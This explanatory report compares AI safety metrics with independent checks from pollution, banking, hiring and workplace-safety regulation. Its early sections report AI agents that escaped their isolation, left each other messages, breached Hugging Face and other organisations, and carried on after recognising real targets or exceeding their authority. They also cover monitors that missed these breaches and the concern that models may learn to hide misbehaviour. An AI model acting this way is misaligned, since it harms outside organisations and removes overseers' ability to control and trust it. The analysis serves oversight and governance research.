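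Results after safeguards also hold only when the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report. The Next Web gave the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing a copy of the model with working filters could not have revealed this gap.

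### The breaches disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when the company was training research models it did not intend to release. The software agents running on these models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages on an internal server and to reach the internet through it.

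In July, agents stuck on a difficult cyber test used these methods to look for answers elsewhere. From 11 July they exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, took credentials and obtained some private data. One internal research model was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity on 9 July, two days before agents broke in, so the breach does not suggest that the company had underestimated its models' hacking ability. These tests lacked the protections OpenAI used for its public products. When OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure, the rate fell more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A rating based on the public product would have provided little information about the conditions in which the breach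 occurred.

On 26 June, METR, an outside group, wrote that OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use was a reassuring sign that the company would catch catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model with dangerous goals of its own. That same day, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator access to the internal server. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of this activity. OpenAI was not running its monitors for the models' reasoning on the tests that led to the breach.

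METR based its reassurance partly on incidents that OpenAI chose to share. It warned that an outside tester cannot confirm such a conclusion without deep access to a company's systems. It also said it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because the models could have learned to hide it. A fall in detected misbehaviour would then be ambiguous, like a fall in reported incidents.

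After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. According to the instructions, the models were offline, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on.

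The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and continued after recognising that its systems were real. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that this might be a real attack but convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
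- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It later explained that its first search had missed some of the transcripts. The number of known incidents rose from zero to three and then to four because of better searching, without any new breach.

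### Were the risk ratings wrong?

Anthropic's system cards use "alignment risk" to mean the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. In April 2026, Anthropic rated this risk very low for Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models, and admitted errors in its training, monitoring and security. In June, it also rated the risk very low for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that rating for Fable 5 on 24 July, the day the company identified the three breaches. Anthropic raised the rating from very low to low in August, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

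| Date in 2026 | Rating or event |
|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview: very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Mythos 5: very low |
| 24 July | Opus 5 system card repeats very low for Fable 5 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches |
| August | Risk report: low |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1: low |

One reading is that Anthropic's ratings missed a real danger. Its models had already attacked real organisations when the company called the risk very low, and neither its tests nor its monitoring had alerted it. Opus 4.7 continued even after it recognised a real target, so mistaken beliefs cannot fully explain its conduct. Such behaviour also did not require a configuration mistake. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate UK AI Security Institute test that gave it internet access by design.

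CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company also concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Some of OpenAI's agents had reasoned that they were probably exceeding their authority but carried on.

The other reading is that the ratings concerned a far more severe harm, thousands of deaths rather than stolen credentials and a few hundred rows of data. Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own in the three incidents it disclosed in July, and considers them closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In its August risk report, the company maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, according to The Next Web.

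The second reading is right about what the rating meant, but the breaches are still evidence about catastrophic risk. Suppose a reviewer gives a 90% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 2%, for an average of 0.29%. If breaches like these are three times as likely in the 2% case, the reviewer should raise the chance of that case from 10% to 25%. The average risk then roughly doubles to 0.58%, even though no catastrophe has occurred and the reviewer still thinks the lower figure is more likely.

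These numbers are invented, but the reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to raise its rating. It also suggests that the earlier rating of "very low" was too confident, since it relied partly on monitoring that had missed the breaches. It is harder to tell whether "low" is correct. The system card's summary gives no probability for either rating, so nobody can check the ratings against later events, as they could with a weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain.

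### Models that the public cannot use

A company may withhold a model that does badly in its safety tests. A headline metric based on releases, such as the number of dangerous models on the market, would count this as a success. That is partly justified, because the public cannot misuse a model it cannot access.

A company can still use an unreleased model for research, programming or tests. Suppose a public release would have led to 10 million tasks a month, with one serious unauthorised action per million tasks, or 10 a month. If staff instead run 100,000 tasks a month without the usual safeguards, and the rate is 100 times higher, there are also 10 such actions a month, but a release-based metric would show none of them.

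Shelving a release shifts risk inside the company only if the company then uses the model more internally than it otherwise would have. If internal use stays the same, shelving removes the risk from public use and leaves the internal risk unchanged. OpenAI had never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, which makes it a clear example of internal risk. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

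Some reporting now covers internal use of models. California's SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to address internal use. Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model if the company decides the model could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 in its August report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

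To judge internal risk, an outsider would need to know how much a company uses its unreleased models, how much of that use it monitors and how often something goes wrong. Anthropic has published part of this for Mythos 5.1. When it monitored internal use, it found that the model worked around safety controls, or started other agents without permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies. This rate is of limited use without the number of replies, because it could mean up to 100 cases in a million replies or 10,000 in 100 million.

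## Field studies that checked reports against independent measurements

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figure for internal misbehaviour, because the company holds the records. They would need a measurement that the company neither produces nor controls, like the survey of bank customers in the payments example. Researchers have obtained such measurements for factories, city air and bank loans. The nearest case in AI governance is from New York City, where a second reviewer checked a regulator's work on hiring software.

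### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity:

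**impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8 (24/30). The employer's main duties are to measure and disclose this ratio, so an employer can comply even when the ratio is low.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had published and identified one problem. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, reported that its staff had reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

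The figure of 17 is a count of problems, and one company could account for several, for example by hiring an auditor who was not independent and also failing to post the results properly. Dividing 17 by 32 therefore does not give the share of companies that broke the law.

A violation is "potential" if the Comptroller's staff thought a company had not met a requirement, but no one with the power to enforce the law had investigated and decided. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to fully investigate all of the potential violations, so the true number is unknown. Still, if only four of the 17 were real, the city would have missed at least three. The city plausibly undercounted, because its reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the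 city's technology office.

Neither count measures citywide compliance. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published bias audits, so an employer that ignored the law and published nothing could not have been among them.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. If real callers fared the same way, the department received one in four of the complaints people tried to make. The city has promised to route calls better, so complaints may rise even if employers behave as before.

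Some software also falls outside the law. An employer has to comply only if it relies solely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that gives a biased score and an interview equal weight does not need a bias audit, even though the score can still lead the employer to reject an applicant.

The Comptroller's review was independent of the city department, but both examined documents that employers had published, and neither measured how often the software led to discrimination. The case is good evidence that a regulator's count of violations can depend heavily on how carefully its staff look, but it doesn't show whether the law has made hiring fairer.

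### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured both the reports and the pollution itself. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

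Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

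The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants without telling the auditors beforehand.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the engineers found only 19% in that range. These shares may not hold across all plants in the state, because the researchers chose this sample mainly to cover auditors who worked under both systems.

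The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, as would happen if auditors made up readings just below the limit. Plants knew when the auditor would come and could have run their cleaning equipment that day, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. This could explain why some of the auditors' readings were lower than the engineers', but cleaning up for a visit would not raise a very low reading to just below the limit.

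Across eight air and water pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings for the same plants. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems. The results differed sharply from what the auditors' reports alone would have suggested:

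| Outcome | Old system | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit, over two years | 83% | 15 points lower |
| Independent readings within the limit, after the experiment | 57% | 3 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Average pollution in the independent readings | 0.08 standard deviations above the reference level | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

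After the reform, plants emitted less pollution, but auditors reported a larger share of it. An official with only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

Average pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the plant was less than 50% over the limit. A plant that went from 12 times the limit to six times would halve its pollution and reduce its risk of closure, but a pass-or-fail figure would show no improvement.

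The size of the average reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. Several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, which made the new system look better. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had a record of violations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

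Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system. Better auditors therefore cannot explain the change in reporting, and this is strong evidence that the incentives mattered.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The pollution auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the incentive helped. But every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

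Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might fade after the two years they studied, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

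### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Even an accurate instrument can give a misleading average if people know when it is running. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to decide whether counties meet national limits on particle pollution. Many monitors run only every sixth day, because a site costs about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. The EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

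*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used NASA satellite data to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Very little else follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause. Zou also checked places and times where nobody had a reason to respond to it:

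| Place or time | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Sites monitored every sixth day | 1.6% |
| The same sites, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| The same sites, after a month far below the limit | None detected |
| Sites monitored every third day | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Sites monitored every day | None detected |
| Former six-day sites, after the monitor closed | None detected |

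The gap appeared when a county was at risk of failing and went away once the monitor was removed. An innocent explanation that fits both facts is hard to find.

After a monitor closed, pollution rose on days when it would have run and barely changed on the others. Before the closure, people had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days without polluting more later to compensate. The cuts were therefore real, but they covered only one day in six, and the official average was calculated as if that day were typical.

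A hypothetical county shows why this matters. Suppose its monitors record an average of 14.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, just under the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. If pollution is 7% higher on the other five days, the true average is

**(14.5 + 5 × 15.5) ÷ 6 ≈ 15.3**

The county passes although its air exceeds the limit.

Zou could not identify who was cutting pollution. Local governments probably played some part. When the air is bad, many ask residents to drive less and save energy, and these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. But the schedule affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can explain only part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product factories, which usually run well below capacity and so can more easily move production to another day.

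The satellite is an imperfect check on the monitors. It passes over once each morning and measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide, while a monitor samples the air at one point on the ground, usually over 24 hours. The 1.6% gap may therefore differ from the gap in the air people breathed. This should not affect the comparison between days much, because the satellite measured every day the same way.

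Random monitoring dates might not solve the problem, because staff have to collect the filters by hand and need to know the dates in advance. Zou doubts that staff could keep the dates from local polluters if local governments are involved. More frequent monitoring looks more promising, because the gap was much smaller at sites that monitored every third day.

Monitors can also miss pollution because someone turns them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for shutdowns timed to avoid bad readings. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. In the simulated audits described earlier, a company escaped detection similarly, by submitting less evidence when its results were poor.

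### Banks' risk models and actual defaults

AI developers rate the risk of their own models, much as banks rate the risk of their own loans. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their own capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers do not repay. Under international rules that Germany adopted in the 2000s, a bank could use its own models to estimate how risky each loan was. Capital is expensive, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less of it.

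The amount of capital a bank must hold against a loan depends on the loan's risk weight. With a basic requirement of 8%, a loan of €1 million needs €80,000 of capital at a risk weight of 100%, but only €40,000 at 50%. Regulators wanted capital to match risk more closely, but the rule also gave banks a reason to underestimate the risk.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared German banks' estimates of default risk with how often borrowers later defaulted. The banks moved to the new model-based rules in stages, so the researchers could also compare loans under those rules with loans under the older ones.

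The study found that the banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, a bank that predicted a 1% default rate on 10,000 loans would expect 100 defaults but see 150 to 200. Loans made under the model-based rules also had higher default rates and larger losses than the other loans, even though they had much lower risk weights and banks therefore held less capital against them.

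A bank can underestimate defaults without manipulating its model, because a model built on data from good years would predict too few defaults in a recession. But a recession should hurt loans under both sets of rules, so it does not easily explain why the model-based loans did worse.

The interest rates are stronger evidence. Behn and colleagues report that banks charged more for the loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. In effect, the banks had two measures of risk and gave the regulator the more favourable one. Some of the difference could still be innocent, for instance if loan officers knew things about borrowers that the models left out.

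Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this study did not assign banks or loans to the new rules at random. If those that moved first were already different from the rest, that could explain part of the difference in defaults. The finding that banks underestimated defaults does not depend on comparing these two groups, because it comes from checking the banks' own predictions against actual defaults.

In a brief on the same study, the researchers argue for simpler and more transparent rules. Their evidence is a good reason not to let banks choose their own risk figures unchecked. But if simple rules require the same capital for a safe loan and a risky one, a bank has an incentive to make the risky one, because it can charge more interest.

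### Random inspections and workplace injuries

Checking reports against reality does not always reveal failure. In California, researchers found that government safety inspections really did reduce injuries.

The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where something has gone wrong. Suppose a factory that normally has five injuries a year has ten one year through bad luck, and is inspected as a result. The next year the number returns to five. The inspection appears to have halved injuries, but they would have fallen just as much without it. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

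California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. After the inspections, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

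Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were about to improve anyway, but it does not rule out under-reporting. An employer who has just been inspected might discourage workers from reporting injuries to avoid another inspection. Reported injuries would then fall even though just as many people got hurt.

The fall in costs is the best evidence against the explanation that employers were hiding injuries. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, because a worker with a small cut can go without filing a claim, while someone who needs surgery and months off work usually cannot. In a hypothetical group of 100 injuries, 90 are minor and cost $1,000 each, and ten are serious and cost $50,000 each, for a total of $590,000. If employers hid nine of the minor injuries, the count would fall by 9% but the cost by only 1.5%.

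In the study, costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, so the average cost of a reported injury dropped by about 18%. Hiding minor injuries would have raised that average. Under-reporting could explain the result only if employers had also suppressed many expensive claims, which is much harder when injured workers depend on the money. The cost figure is probably less precise than the injury rate, though, because a few serious accidents can change it a lot.

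Lower exposure is also an unlikely explanation. If inspections had forced companies to shrink, fewer people would have been at work to get injured, but Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had found no effect on employment or wages and no reduction in sales.

The study does not show why inspections worked. Employers may have responded to fines, to the inspector's advice or to the reminder that someone was watching. The result also comes from dangerous industries in one state, so Levine's claim that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year relies on more assumptions than the comparison itself.

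### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses its own testers, knows when they will test and calculates its own risk rating has incentives and opportunities similar to those of a Gujarat plant, a US county and a German bank. It would be surprising if no developer ever acted on them. The Gujarat experiment gives grounds for optimism, because the same auditors became far more accurate when their pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

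The effect sizes do not carry over to AI. Engineers can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment at the same chimney two weeks later. Two teams that test an AI model may choose different tasks and scoring rules, and the developer may have updated the model between tests. A gap between their results would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty than the gap in Gujarat.

A more basic difference is that people can count emissions, defaults and injuries, but not catastrophes that have never happened. A predicted default rate of 1% on 10,000 independent loans implies 100 defaults, and chance would rarely move the total by more than about 20. If 150 borrowers default, the prediction was almost certainly wrong.

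A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of low risk. If ten AI companies each claim a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe per year, the chance that none of them causes one in five years is 95% if they are right and still 61% if the true risk is ten times higher.

Some AI harms can be counted, as loan defaults can. An outside body could tally fraudulent payments, unfair rejections of job applicants or unauthorised actions by AI agents, and compare the totals with what companies report. This would help reduce those harms and show which companies report honestly. But a chemical plant can prevent most slips and falls without making an explosion any less likely, and an AI company could likewise reduce everyday errors without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

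## Evaluation designs for AI governance and their limits

A regulator who suspects that a safety metric has improved for the wrong reason can choose a measurement that would give a different result if that were true. In the payments example, inspecting the queue would have revealed the postponement, and surveying bank customers would have revealed the relabelled frauds.

| False explanation | Design that can exclude it | Main weakness |
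|---|---|---|
| Harm will come later | A follow-up period fixed in advance, and comparison at equal capability as well as equal date | Nobody may know how long the delay could last |
| Companies stay just inside a limit | A count of cases on each side of the limit | It takes many cases |
| Companies misreport | Auditors whom the companies do not choose or pay, on dates they do not know | The harm has to be measurable |
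| Models behave better in tests | An estimate of the Evaluation Differential | It takes data from ordinary use |
| Risk has moved elsewhere | A measurement of the group the rule does not cover | That group may be hard to observe |
| Something else changed | Random or staggered introduction, with a comparison group | There are few AI developers, and they sell in the same markets |

### Follow-up periods for postponed harm

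Suppose 100 companies are about to give their AI agents access to customers' email. A regulator picks 50 at random and makes them wait six months. Staff are inexperienced at first, so the agents leak the most data soon after they get access. Each group of 50 companies has 60 leaks in its first six months of access, 30 in the next six, 10 in the six after that, and then none.

| Months since the rule began | Total leaks, no wait | Total leaks, six-month wait | Apparent reduction |
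|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 90 | 60 | 33% |
| 18 | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| 24 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

An official who counted leaks for only one year would conclude that the rule had prevented a third of them, but a second year of counting would show that it had prevented none. Random selection does not prevent this mistake, because the two groups do differ at month 12.

The regulator should therefore choose the follow-up period before seeing any results. Otherwise an official who wanted good news could pick month 12. The period also has to cover both the delay and the time harm takes to appear, which here total 6 + 18 = 24 months.

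The regulator can get an answer sooner, by month 12, if it compares the groups six months after each got access. Each group has had 60 leaks by that stage. If the companies had used the wait to fix their agents, the second group might have had only 40, which would be evidence of a real reduction.

For AI development, the equivalent is to compare models of equal capability, such as one from a company that paused and one from a company that did not. But capability is hard to measure consistently. METR estimated a single model's time horizon at anywhere from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating, so the evaluator should also fix the measure of capability in advance. This comparison leaves out the state hazard that builds up during the extra months, so the evaluator still needs the comparison by date.

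### Clusters just below a limit

When companies adjust their conduct or their reports to stay inside a limit, cases tend to pile up just below it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A researcher could test for avoidance of that limit in four steps:

1. Sort models into bands by the amount of computing used to train them.
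2. Set aside the bands next to the limit and fit a smooth curve to the others.
3. Use the curve to predict how many models would be in the bands next to the limit if the limit did not exist.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual numbers.

Suppose the curve predicts four models in the band just below the limit and four in the band just above, but the researcher finds nine below and none above. Nine or more models would fall in the lower band by chance about 2% of the time, and none would fall in the upper band about as often. The five extra models below the limit also roughly match the four missing above it, as one would expect if companies had moved models below the limit.

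Many training runs can use about the same amount of computing for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the popularity of a particular size of computer cluster. The researcher should therefore repeat the test on models from before the law, and at amounts of computing that have no legal significance.

A cluster of AI models just below a computing limit could mean that companies trained smaller models or that they undercounted the computing they used. Independent records of their hardware would help distinguish the two. In Gujarat, independent readings showed that false reports caused most of the cluster below the limit on particle emissions. The distinction may matter less for the risk from AI models, because a model trained with 1% less computing than the limit is about as dangerous as one trained with 1% more.

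Careful wording can remove some of the easier ways around a limit. The Illinois law counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total, so a company cannot stay below 10^26 by splitting its training into stages. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

Nvidia's response to export controls on AI chips is a real example of designing a product to fit under a limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing power unchanged. The A800 was legal to export until the United States changed its criteria a year later to cover it. In the meantime, sales of restricted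 chips could have fallen to zero while Chinese companies continued to buy nearly the same computing power.

One such case is informative because the product's specifications are public. The statistical test is harder to use on AI models because few developers train models with close to 10^26 operations. If we expect only one model per band, even three models just below the limit would be weak evidence.

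### Uncovered groups and comparison groups

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that firms reorganise to avoid regulatory thresholds and that risk moves to less visible actors. The argument relies largely on an analogy with how students and universities respond to academic rules. It gives good reason to look for displacement but does not measure how much there is.

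Displacement can also make a comparison group misleading. Suppose a law covers ten companies but not ten similar ones, and each group normally has 100 incidents a year. The law shifts some risky business, and 20 incidents a year, from the first group to the second. The covered companies then have 80 incidents and the others 120. Someone who used the second group to estimate what would have happened without the law would conclude that the law had cut incidents by a third, although the total is still 200.

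An evaluator can avoid this error by adding up incidents across both groups, or by comparing markets between which business cannot easily move. Risk can shift in the same way within a company, from public products to internal use. The Illinois law requires large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries put internal use on record, but they still rely on the company's own assessments.

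With a suitable comparison group, the evaluator can separate a law's effect from other changes:

**effect = change in the covered group − change in the comparison group**

If incidents per million tasks fall from 20 to 12 in a state with a new law, and from 20 to 15 in a state without one, the law's estimated effect is −8 − (−5) = −3 incidents per million tasks. This assumes that both states would have followed the same trend without the law, so that five of the eight fewer incidents would have disappeared anyway. Staggered introduction allows a second check. If the other state adopts the law a year later and has a similar extra fall, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation.

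Few laws on advanced AI allow such a comparison, because the same companies sell the same models everywhere. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, which in effect makes their rules a national standard. This leaves evaluators without an unaffected state for comparison. A regulator could instead randomize the order of developers' first audits and compare those already audited with those still waiting. With perhaps a dozen developers, though, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

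### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

Evaluators have more freedom when they can randomise people rather than companies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. Many developers infer this risk from benchmarks instead.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

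| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and it excludes people who dropped out. For the core tasks, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

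Because so few people succeeded, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit for the average beginner, but it does not show that AI has no benefit. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

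Models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but those scores would have been a poor guide to what beginners could do with the models' help. In one task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells, whereas a chatbot only describes it.

Complete success may also be too strict a measure. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Results can also differ for digital tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital tasks relevant to biosecurity as those with only the internet.

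Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants received the materials and laboratory they needed, which a real attacker would have to find. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a determined attacker might use it better. The result also concerns models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so some of the participants' early work used models that were out of date by the end.

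The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders gave advice on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they had little room to choose a favourable result afterwards.

### Insurance claims for driverless cars

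A company can leave incidents out of its own reports more easily than it can leave out insurance claims, because people who want compensation have a reason to file them. Two studies used insurance claims to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In the first, from 2023, Waymo had no injury claims in 3.8 million miles. Human drivers had 1.11 per million miles, a rate that would produce about four claims over the same distance.

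The second is *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), which covers 25.3 million miles. It compares Waymo's claims with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance:

| Type of claim | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

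Two injury claims are so few that they are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the reduction in injury claims could be as low as 72% or as high as 99%. Even a 72% reduction is a large improvement, and a change in how journalists cover crashes could not have produced it.

Employees of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re wrote both studies, and Waymo supplied its own mileage, so the regulated party helped produce the measurement. Outsiders would need the claims and mileage records to confirm it. The comparison is also fair only if the human drivers drove on similar roads in similar conditions. These studies are still better evidence than a count of press reports, because they adjust for distance driven and use claims, which the injured party can file.

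Data from 25.3 million miles of driving provide almost no information about deaths. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so even with human drivers one would expect only about a quarter of a death over that distance.

### What a frontier audit would verify

Outsiders cannot use most of these designs without access to a company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a developer's safety claims are true, and whether its systems and practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

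The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the rest. A company might have a well-protected public chatbot while its staff use a research model with wider permissions. It might also replace a safety filter a week after the audit, making the published finding out of date.

The four assurance levels differ in how much auditors see and therefore in which errors they can catch:

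| Level | Duration | Likely to detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Gaps between what documents say and what staff do |
| 2 | Several months or more | Favourable test results picked from a larger set | Secret training runs, problems in areas not sampled |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that disables the monitoring itself |
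| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

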